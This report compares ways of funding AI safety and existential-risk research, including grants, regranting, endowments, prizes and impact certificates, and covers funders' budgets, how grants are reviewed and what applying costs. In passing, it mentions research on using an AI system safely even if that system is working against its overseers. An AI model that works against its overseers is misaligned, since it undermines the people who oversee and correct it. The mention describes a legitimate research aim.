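# Ways of funding research on existential risk and AI safety: grants, endowments, prizes and markets compared

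## What is being paid for, and what are the ways to pay for it?

Existential risk research studies dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety research, now its best-funded branch, covers technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Few customers want to buy either kind of research, so philanthropists, governments and AI companies have to decide how to pay for it.

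Papers are the most familiar thing the money buys, but it also buys evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several paid for by a fund that the AI industry set up in 2023. The nonprofit SecureBio tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Other money goes into public data and methods. Epoch AI tracks AI progress, while Redwood Research works on ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its overseers. Policy groups such as the Institute for Law & AI analyse regulation. Some of the money goes to recruiting future researchers. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who leave another career for AI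 safety or biosecurity.

These outputs differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Another laboratory can rerun an evaluation, but it may take years to tell whether a training grant produced a good researcher. Even then, nobody knows what that person would have done without the grant.

### Why the market pays too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who do not pay cannot be excluded. A lower chance of human extinction fits this definition almost perfectly. It protects everyone alive, whether or not they pay, and it protects future generations, who stand to gain the most and cannot pay at all. Each potential funder does better by waiting for someone else to pay, so total spending falls short of what the protection is worth to everyone together.

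Companies pay for some safety research because it improves their products. A model that follows instructions sells better than one that embarrasses its maker. They have much less reason to fund work that mostly helps rivals, or that might show a product should be delayed. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna, who with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the field's largest donor, describes "immense competitive pressure" to advance the technology and says that managing its risks takes coordination across companies and countries. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies invest substantially in the safety of their models, but still calls for independent institutions to evaluate them. Tuna and Zaremba both help give money to this kind of work, so their agreement is weak evidence, but the argument from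 public goods doesn't depend on it.

A buyer who wanted to pay for results would struggle to tell whether the research had worked. Feedback is slow, and the final test is whether a catastrophe is avoided. If it is, the research may have prevented it, or there may never have been a danger. Buyers therefore rely on proxies, such as whether other researchers build on a paper or a company adopts a method, but researchers can do well on these measures without making anyone safer.

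No one knows the deadline either. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how the largest funder in the field plans around this. Its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years but is uncertain, and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it takes much longer. One of its AI teams plans only for AI arriving soon, while the others hedge across different dates. An investment fund that pays out over fifty years is in effect betting on a later date than a funder that spends all its money by 2028.

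### Push, pull and six ways of paying

A funder can pay researchers before they do the work, for effort or for a plan (push funding), or promise money for a result and pay only once the result exists (pull funding).

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of success. With push funding, the funder must finance five such projects, on average, to get one success, and so pays $5 million for it. With pull funding the funder can wait, but a team that wants to break even will start only if the reward R, multiplied by the chance of success p, covers the cost C:

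p × R ≥ C, and therefore R ≥ C / p = $1 million / 0.2 = $5 million.

On average, a success costs the same under push and pull funding. Under push funding, the funder loses $1 million when a project fails and has to guess the odds of success. Pull funding shifts both the loss and the guess to the team, which may know its own work better. In practice the reward has to exceed $5 million, because teams want compensation for the risk of ruin and the risk that a rival gets there first. A team without savings cannot enter unless somebody advances the money.

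| Way of paying | Who decides | When the money moves | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant (push) | The funder's grantmakers | Before the work | The funder |
| Regranting (push) | Individuals to whom the funder gives budgets | Before the work | The funder |
| Endowment (push) | The donor picks the institution, whose trustees or staff pick the work | To the institution at the start, then to researchers year by year | The institution, which also carries the investment risk |
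| Inducement prize (pull) | The sponsor sets the goal and judges rule on entries | After someone meets the goal | Researchers and their backers |
| Advance market commitment (pull) | The sponsor writes the specification and buyers choose whether to order | When a product that meets the specification sells | Developers and their investors |
| Impact certificate (pull, with private money up front) | Investors pick projects and a later buyer judges the results | From investors early, from the final buyer late | Investors |

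Grants are the main way of funding AI safety. A grantmaker, meaning a person who finds, assesses and recommends projects, may respond to applications, issue a request for proposals on stated subjects, or look for someone to start a new organisation. The money may be tied to one project or come as general support, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit. For example, BlueDot's $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient Giving is general support.

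Regranting lets more people make that judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its Speculation Grants programme, about 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

An endowment is money invested so that the returns, or a small yearly share of the whole, pay for work over the long term. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, has capital on the scale of an endowment, but holds it as a stake in a single company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value at the end of 2025 and reports about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of that value. The foundation received its present stake only during 2025, so the ratio is weak evidence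 of its future giving.

Prizes exist in the field on a smaller scale. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories, which would check one another for security risks before releasing a model. It will also consider grants to teams that want to attempt this, and this mix of push and pull funding helps entrants without capital. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, had paid $75,000 for existing research by the end of September 2026. This is retroactive funding, since nobody specified the work in advance. An impact certificate adds a market to retroactive funding. It is a tradable claim on the credit for a project, or on later rewards, and an investor who buys one early supplies the money that the researcher lacks. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy,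 or to subsidise purchases of, a product that meets a stated specification, so it requires a product that somebody can specify.

This report compares these arrangements on five criteria. Incentives are the behaviour an arrangement rewards. A grant rewards a convincing proposal, and a prize rewards whatever its rules measure. Independence is the researcher's freedom to choose questions and publish answers that the payer dislikes. The work of deciding includes the hours spent by applicants as well as by grantmakers and judges. Tolerance of failure is how far researchers can try things that will probably not work without losing their income. Capacity for large sums is whether a method that places $10 million sensibly can also place $1 billion. Grants are already under strain here. Muehlhauser (2026), in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes a severe shortage of people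 to assess them. No arrangement does well on all five criteria. For instance, paying only for success protects funders from losing money on failed projects but moves those losses to researchers.

### Who pays, and how much

AI safety first drew visible philanthropic funding in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in California, ran a grant round with $10 million from Elon Musk. Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute $1 million and, Forbes India reports, put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, opened in 2017, and SFF in 2019. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, gave about $20 million to AI safety projects by June, and collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, and an industry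 body started its own fund. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, 35 times Musk's gift, while the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties a further wave of money to two stock-market listings. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had listed by late November.

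The table below gives one compiler's estimates from the bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition. Manifund, itself a small funder, describes them as a rough summary and often best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | Donated to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
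| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | no figure | $100M |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform for joint grant rounds, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
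| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes fast grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Open platform for proposals and regranting | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

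The rows overlap, so their sum would overstate the total. Moskovitz's money backs the first row, makes up $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and also goes to Lightcone Commons, so the field depends more on one fortune than it appears to from a list of thirteen names. The forecasts also change. In the summer of 2026, the same bulletin forecast $350 million from Longview and $30 million from SFF.

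Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, the sum of two public lists of Coefficient's grants, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). The second list may include work beyond AI, and both lists omit grants that Coefficient does not publish. The two totals cover different portfolios, and neither is an exact count of AI safety giving. On either figure, AI received between a third and two fifths of Coefficient's giving, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at just over $1 billion across all causes.

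The sources agree more closely for 2026. Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work that year, and Muehlhauser, who works there, expected about that much from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation alone. Part of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in later years, because some grants cover more than one year. Redwood's grant of more than $70 million runs for two years, and Epoch's $68 million grant runs for three.

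The evidence for the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is much weaker. The figure of zero for 2025 looks about right, because Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits under a community programme that year, nearly all of the $41 million that EconoTimes reports. For 2026, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was still finalising more than $130 million in grants across biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI, as well as model safety. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

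The table does not include public programmes or gifts in kind. For example, the American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on AI interpretability, control and related subjects. The chipmaker Nvidia has also promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

AI companies' internal safety work falls outside all six mechanisms. A company pays its safety researchers from revenue and investors' money, and its managers choose what they work on. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says that leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, and that outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans. Its $7.5 million went to the Alignment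 Project, a fund of more than £27 million created by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute selects the projects, most of which receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI continues its own safety work on a separate budget.

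## How is a grant decided, and what does deciding cost?

The UK AI Security Institute uses expert reviewers to choose among proposals for its Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving relies mostly on the judgement of one employee per grant, and Safeguarded AI, another British public programme, grew out of a single researcher's plan. All three are push funding, so somebody has to guess how the work will turn out. They differ in who guesses and in how much work applicants must do first.

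### The investigator

At Coefficient Giving, an employee called the investigator takes charge of a proposal, questions the applicant, forms their own view and writes a recommendation for a senior colleague. The investigator can also change the proposal, for example by asking for more money for one strand and less for another, suggesting a hire, or making the second half of the grant depend on a milestone. Investigators have to persuade people inside the organisation, because a project that looks clearly good to someone who has followed a subfield for months may look obscure to the executive who approves it.

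Coefficient Giving has recently cut back these approvals. It says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, and that it has also dropped steps that caused delay. Its main example is an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

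These cases show that an investigator can work quickly, but they provide little evidence about accuracy. The colleague who signs off starts from the investigator's own write-up, so the second opinion is not independent, and both people can miss a mistake in the write-up.

When a grant comes up for renewal, a grantmaker who already knows the organisation judges what it has done and what it could do with more money. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans, and Epoch AI's latest renewal is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Knowing the organisation saves everyone time, but the grantmaker may also have recommended the original grant, and so have some reason to find that it went well.

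### The panel

Public science agencies divide the judgement among several people from the applicant's field. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, about three reviewers read each application in advance and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). A panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half, and its members vote. The average of their votes determines each application's rank. Officials fund mostly from the top of the ranking, with some freedom to depart from the order. The first payment often comes most of a year after the deadline, and a team that wants to continue after its grant ends must compete again.

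The Alignment Project belongs to this tradition, but the institute controls the subject more closely. It published an agenda of open problems in alignment and invited specialists from fields such as complexity theory and economics to propose work on them. Its expert advisers include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

A panel protects applicants from one person's dislike, and it gives a public body an answer when a politician asks why it paid for something. But averaging scores favours proposals that nobody objects to. On the NIH scale, where 1 is best, an application with scores of 1, 1 and 7 averages 3 and loses to one with three 2s. The panel is right to reject it if the reviewer who gave the 7 spotted a fatal flaw, but if that reviewer merely disliked an unfamiliar approach, the panel has turned down the more promising project.

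### The director with a thesis

The British government launched the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023, modelled partly on the American defence research agency DARPA. ARIA hires programme directors for a few years at a time. Each director writes a thesis about what a field could achieve, publishes it for comment, and then receives a budget to pursue it.

David Dalrymple's thesis for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, concerns AI in settings such as electricity grids, where testing alone cannot rule out rare disasters. Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's planned actions against a mathematical model of the world. The gatekeeper would allow an action only with a proof that it was safe or a calculated upper limit on the probability of harm. ARIA then looked for teams to build the parts, including modelling languages, proof tools and trial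 applications.

The director of such a programme makes the largest decision, the choice of plan, before inviting proposals. Applicants compete to supply parts of that plan, and even a brilliant proposal that does not fit it must find funding elsewhere. During the work the director can expand a strand that goes well and stop one that does not, so renewal is decided continually. An unusual idea needs to convince only the director and the people who hired the director. The weakness is that the projects tend to succeed or fail together. If nobody can write a good enough mathematical model of the world, most of the grants under this thesis lose much of their value at once, whereas a panel's portfolio would contain many unrelated projects.

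### Answering applications and creating grantees

A funder can also wait for proposals or prompt people to submit them. Coefficient has done both on a large scale within two years.

In early 2025, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the funder offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas, marked eight of them as favourites and warned of a high bar in three. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. Those invited to continue sent a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation. A short video call would usually be enough to decide on a small grant, while larger requests led to further discussion of the funder's main doubts. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of the application, subject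 to legal checks before payment. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to AI models to a new research institute.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had tilted the list towards areas its evaluators knew, and it did not claim to rank the areas by importance. One of the three high-bar areas was new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people, even though Open Philanthropy argued in the same call that many current techniques would probably fail on such systems. The high bar may have been sensible, since speculative proposals are hard to judge and many are poor. Still, a researcher using the list to choose a topic would be guided by what the evaluators felt able to assess as well as by what the world needed.

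A call for proposals also depends on someone being ready to apply. Coefficient's appeal *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* argues that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and software for securing AI models. Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff to look for founders.

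Coefficient Giving's largest attempt to fill these gaps is Project Tailwind, launched in 2026. *About Project Tailwind* describes a public call for founders, talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, direct approaches to candidates, and pitch days with partner organisations. Coefficient suggests initiatives but also takes founders' own ideas.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of funding. A "pre-seed" grant of $200,000 to $2 million gives a person or small team 9 to 18 months to test an idea, and applicants don't need a legal entity yet. A "seed" grant of $2 million to $20 million pays for launch and growth over 18 to 36 months. "Scale" funding starts at $20 million and can exceed $200 million. Promising candidates write a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, though especially strong ones may go straight to the meeting. A founder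 whose idea is going well after three months may apply for the next size without waiting for the first grant to run out.

Tailwind borrows this ladder from venture capital, but investors in start-ups can watch revenue. Coefficient warns founders that they will have no such signal, and that even a for-profit company's sales may not reflect its effect on safety. The funder therefore has to make another judgement at each step up.

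It is too early to know what Tailwind's founders will achieve. The best argument for early, speculative grants is an older case. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford, who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. The project became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Supporters of such grants naturally remember MATS, but to know whether they work, one would also need to know how many similar grants failed.

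When someone applies with their own plan, the grantmaker can see that at least one other person believes in it. That check is missing when the grantmaker thinks of the project, recruits a founder and recommends the grant, and a founder who doubts the idea has a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

### How well do reviewers agree?

If grant decisions measured the quality of proposals, two competent reviewers of the same proposal would usually give it similar scores. Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real cancer research applications, and compared the scores and critiques reviewers wrote individually before any meeting.

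The reviewers' scores showed no agreement. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. The written critiques suggested that this was partly because reviewers saw different strengths and weaknesses, and partly because the same number of weaknesses might get a 2 from one reviewer and a 4 from another.

All 25 applications had eventually won NIH money, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers could not rank good applications consistently, not that they cannot tell good science from bad. Ranking good applications is the task they face when an agency has money for only one in five.

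Adding reviewers helps only if they agree to some extent. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' scores of the same applications. A standard formula from the theory of testing gives the reliability R of the average of k reviewers:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between reviewers' scores (r) is 0.2, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.43, and it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.75. If r is 0, which is close to what Pier and colleagues found, reliability stays at zero however many reviewers are added.

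Final scores from a whole panel seem to carry some information about a grant's results, even if individual scores carry little. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications, after adjusting for the applicants' earlier record and other differences. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, though, and researchers and reviewers may favour the same fashionable topics.

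No AI safety funder seems to have published a comparable test of its own grantmakers. They would probably agree with each other more than NIH reviewers do, because they are a small group who read and discuss the same things. But agreement would not show that they were right. Staff who share a view of which risks matter will miss the same projects, and because results are so slow to appear, outsiders can seldom use them to correct the staff.

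### What applications cost

A funder's accounts show what it pays staff to assess proposals, but not the hours applicants spend applying. Those hours come out of the research time that the funder wants to increase.

In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and Graves (2013) surveyed researchers who had applied for project grants from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, and a resubmission 28. They estimated that all 3,727 proposals together took 550 working years, worth A$66 million in salaries. The council funded 731 projects, so applicants spent about three quarters of a working year for each grant awarded. These estimates may be too high because they relied on researchers' memories. The survey also found that researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely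 to win funding.

A smaller round shows how such costs build up. Suppose 500 people each spend 40 hours on an application for one of 25 awards, each of which pays one person for a year. With 2,000 hours in a working year:

Applications: 500 × 40 hours = 20,000 hours = 10 working years

Research that the awards buy: 25 × 1 year = 25 working years

Cost as a share of the research: 10 / 25 = 40%

If three reviewers spend three hours each on every application, they add 4,500 hours, or more than two further working years.

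Screening in two stages sharply reduces the time spent on applications. If the 500 applicants each spend two hours on a short note, and the funder invites 75 of them to write the 40-hour version, the total falls to 4,000 hours, or two working years, which is 8 per cent of the research. Open Philanthropy screened this way with a 300-word first step, as does the $10 million call in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Astralis says that its first form should take someone with a project in mind under an hour, and it promises a final decision within eight weeks. However, a funder that rejects 425 people based on a short note will lose some good projects whose applicants write poor notes.

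Funders cannot eliminate the effort of applying just by asking applicants to work less on their proposals. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) explains why, treating a grant round as a contest in which every applicant spends effort to enter and only some win.

1. Researchers know roughly how good their ideas are, but the funder sees only their proposals.
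2. The funder has a fixed number of awards and gives them to the strongest proposals.
3. Any researcher can strengthen a proposal by working longer on it, and this takes less effort for someone with a better idea.
4. Each researcher keeps working until the gain in the chance of winning no longer justifies the extra time. When rivals improve their proposals, the standard rises and the others must work harder to keep the same chance.
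5. Once everyone has adjusted, better ideas come with stronger proposals, so the funder does pick the better ideas. It learns which they are only because all the applicants, including the losers, have spent time that they could have spent on research.

In an extreme case, applicants could spend as much time competing for awards as the awards pay for. Suppose the 500 applicants in the example above are equally good, and each values an award at the year of work it pays for, or 2,000 hours. A 5 per cent chance of winning is then worth 100 hours, so each applicant could spend up to 100 hours before applying stopped being worthwhile. If all of them did, they would use 50,000 hours, or 25 working years, competing for 25 one-year awards. Real applicants differ, and those with better ideas come out ahead, so the loss is usually smaller.

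Gross and Bergstrom conclude that the effort wasted on writing proposals can be comparable to the scientific value of the funded research, especially when awards are few. If researchers also need grants for promotion or prestige, they will put more effort into proposals than the science is worth, and a small programme can then set science back overall. They suggest partial lotteries, or funding researchers for past success.

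Much AI safety funding does not follow the model's second step. Open Philanthropy did not fix the number of awards in its 2025 call, and was ready to spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough. When a funder pays for everything above a certain standard, one applicant's improvement does not displace another applicant, so competition is much weaker. The model fits better where the budget is fixed, as it is for most public agencies. It also leaves out a benefit of writing proposals, since planning a project can improve it or lead the researcher to drop it.

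AI writing tools may weaken the third step. If AI can write a polished proposal for a weak idea as easily as for a strong one, the funder learns little about the idea from the polish. Coefficient already filters out Tailwind submissions that its software flags as AI-generated, and it relies on the pitch meeting, where founders have to answer questions.

### What the process rewards

Applicants who depend on grants learn to please the funder. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka, who launched the joint funding platform, as saying that applicants have reason to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Applicants to his platform must answer only four questions: what they are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. The short form saves time, but applicants still have the same reason to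 oversell.

A researcher can also raise the odds of winning a grant by promising a safe result. The surest way to deliver one is to propose work that is nearly finished and spend part of the money on starting something else. Where a funder holds researchers to their plans, this lets them explore while appearing to follow the plan, but the funder learns little from the proposal about the riskier work it is paying for.

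Grants also give teams little reason to cut costs. Because a grant covers expected expenses, a team that finds a way to do the work for half the price gains nothing by saying so, and may receive half as much. Under a fixed prize, the team would keep the difference. Coefficient has reasons to favour larger budgets, since it wants grantees to pay for enough computing power and offer salaries that compete with those of AI companies. But if applicants know that a funder likes ambitious budgets, the investigator has to push them to economise, and investigators' time is Coefficient's scarcest resource.

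Funders are tempted to prefer projects where an outsider can quickly see what the money bought. A benchmark with a website is easier to defend to a board than two years of thinking about a badly defined problem. Funders are also tempted to choose prestigious applicants, because a grantmaker gets little blame when a grant to a famous professor fails.

Employers can see when a grant fails, but they have no record of the good projects a grantmaker turned down, unless somebody else funds one and it succeeds. Suppose project A has a 90 per cent chance of producing benefits worth twice its cost, while project B has a 10 per cent chance of producing benefits worth 50 times its cost. On average, A returns 1.8 times the money and B returns 5 times. A grantmaker who funds ten projects like B should expect nine failures, and a colleague who funds ten like A should expect one. If their employer judges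 them by failures, it will promote the colleague, even though the colleague's grants return less on average.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group that had just run out of money published a long criticism of how AI safety funders decide. Five major institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy, had declined to support the group. He complained that they used informal and subjective judgement, and that none had told him what results they expected or how his group had fallen short. He had an obvious grievance, but he also had experience of another system.

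In an earlier job he had run grant competitions for homelessness services under American federal rules. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had pledged, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the final scores were public. He wanted AI safety funders to publish a similar rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and to score every application against it. They could still overrule the total if they wrote down why.

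The funders did have some criteria. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, such as the applicant's track record, awareness of risks and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them as a whole. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and others could add scores. The fund approved an application if the average passed a threshold, which had risen to 2.9 from between 2.0 and 2.5. Longview Philanthropy published questions it asks and wrote numerical predictions for the grants it recommended to donors. None of this told applicants how much each quality counted or let them check the reason for a refusal.

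Grantmakers gave the critic several answers. One feared that applicants would chase the points, for example by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if the funder counted meetings. The critic replied that a funder could score the quality of meetings too. Scoring works well for homeless shelters, where a funder can directly count the clean beds provided, but less well for alignment research, where countable outputs such as papers and citations are only proxies.

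The NIH and many foundations have formal criteria, though a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund did. He argued more convincingly that no single set of weights could represent the people at his fund, because it deliberately employed people with different principles. Another grantmaker had once favoured estimating how much each project reduced the chance of catastrophe, but now thought such estimates too hard to get right and relied on qualitative best guesses.

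Another explanation was lack of time. The Long-Term Future Fund had told the group that it received too many applications to give feedback, and many of its managers worked only part-time. This excuse is weaker for a large funder. The critic believed that Open Philanthropy spent more than $100 million a year on AI governance, and he calculated that half a per cent of that would pay for at least two people to write and explain rubrics.

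Reviewers in the NIH experiment had written criteria and a common scale and still did not agree, which is evidence against his hope that rubrics would make decisions more accurate. He makes a stronger case that rubrics would help applicants learn what funders expect. He had hired staff without knowing what his funders would count as success, and says that clear expectations might have led him to change the work or turn it down. Written scores would also let a funder check whether it had, for example, consistently marked advocacy below research, and whether it had meant to.

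Coefficient has since moved towards speed and discretion. Tailwind's published guidance describes the founders it wants, from machine learning experts to people who have built companies, but gives no weights for its criteria. Coefficient does not expect to answer every submission. A rubric need not slow such a process much if investigators fill it in only for proposals that reach a meeting.

Funders could cheaply measure how much their decisions depend on who makes them by giving a random tenth of applications to a second investigator, who has not seen the first one's opinion, and comparing the two opinions. A survey in *Open Thread 456*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a related approach as part of an effort to model, and perhaps one day automate, some of the work of AI grantmaking. It asks people who know the field to weight about 80 possible achievements in AI safety. A second version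 asks them to predict the blogger's own answers, so that he can separate differences in worldview from random noise in choosing weights. Averaging several people's scores would reduce the noise, but if grantmakers disagree about what makes AI dangerous, the funder has to decide whose view to follow.

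## Do longer grants with fewer conditions produce better research?

After choosing a researcher, a funder must decide how long the grant will last, what the researcher may spend it on and what happens if the work goes badly. Azoulay and Li (2020) argue in *Scientific Grant Funding* that grants are probably better than patents, prizes or procurement contracts for supporting early, exploratory science. A grant loses much of that advantage if its terms push researchers towards work they already know how to do.

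### Why exploration needs room to fail

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a mathematical model to study how an employer should pay a worker to try new things. In each of the model's two periods, the worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do very little. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success makes it look better than the familiar one.

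Suppose a familiar line of research produces a good result in half of all years. A new approach has a 40 per cent chance of producing a good result every year and a 60 per cent chance of never producing one. A researcher who tries the new approach and fails returns to the familiar one the next year.

Familiar approach, two years: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 good results

New approach, two years: 0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1 good results

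Over five years the gap widens to 2.5 for the familiar approach and 3.2 for the new one, because the researcher has more time to use what they learned in the first year. But if the funder renews grants only after a good first year, the researcher has a 50 per cent chance of keeping their income with the familiar approach and only a 40 per cent chance with the new one.

Manso works out the cheapest payments that would lead a worker to explore new methods when the employer can see only the results. The employer should pay nothing extra for success in the first period, because early success more often comes from the familiar method. It should pay well if the worker succeeds in both periods, and it should pay more for failure followed by success than for success followed by failure.

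If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the employer may do best to reward early failure. That depends on whether early failure or lasting success is better evidence that the worker tried the new method. In the example, the new method leads to two good years in a row 40 per cent of the time and the familiar one 25 per cent, a ratio of 1.6. The first year is bad 60 per cent of the time with the new method and 50 per cent with the familiar one, a ratio of only 1.2. Two good years are therefore better evidence than a bad first year, so the funder should reward lasting success.

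A series of one-year contracts cannot reproduce this scheme. Paying for success in the first year encourages the worker to use the familiar method, while paying for failure tempts the worker to do nothing. Short contracts can still lead the worker to explore if the familiar method is burdensome enough, but they cost the employer more than this scheme would. This exception may matter in AI safety, where many people take up research because they want to work on new ideas.

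In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also discourages risky work. In a later laboratory experiment, people whose pay did not penalize early failure and rewarded later success explored more than people on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to discover a better business strategy.

Manso's scheme depends on timely feedback, because the worker has to know when to abandon the new method. AI safety research often lacks such feedback. A theorist can spend three years on an approach to alignment without learning whether it would work on a system much more capable than today's. A long grant relieves that theorist of the pressure to choose low-risk projects, but they still lack the feedback they need to decide when to stop.

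### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best-known evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity that funds people rather than projects. At the time, the institute appointed scientists for five years, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. Scientists who relied on ordinary NIH grants had shorter review cycles, had promised particular work in advance, and could lose their renewal if a project failed.

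Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They used award winners because Howard Hughes picks outstanding scientists, so a comparison with average NIH grantees would show little about the effect of its funding. They gave more weight to award winners whose careers and publications made a Howard Hughes appointment seem likely. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

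The Howard Hughes investigators published about 39 per cent more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and about 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published about 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. The subjects of their papers moved further from their earlier research, which suggests that they were exploring.

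The flops are weaker evidence of greater risk-taking than they first appear, although supporters of flexible funding often cite them. The number of flops rose by about the same proportion as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that became very highly cited rose by roughly two fifths. Greater risk-taking could explain this pattern, but so could better scientists with bigger laboratories.

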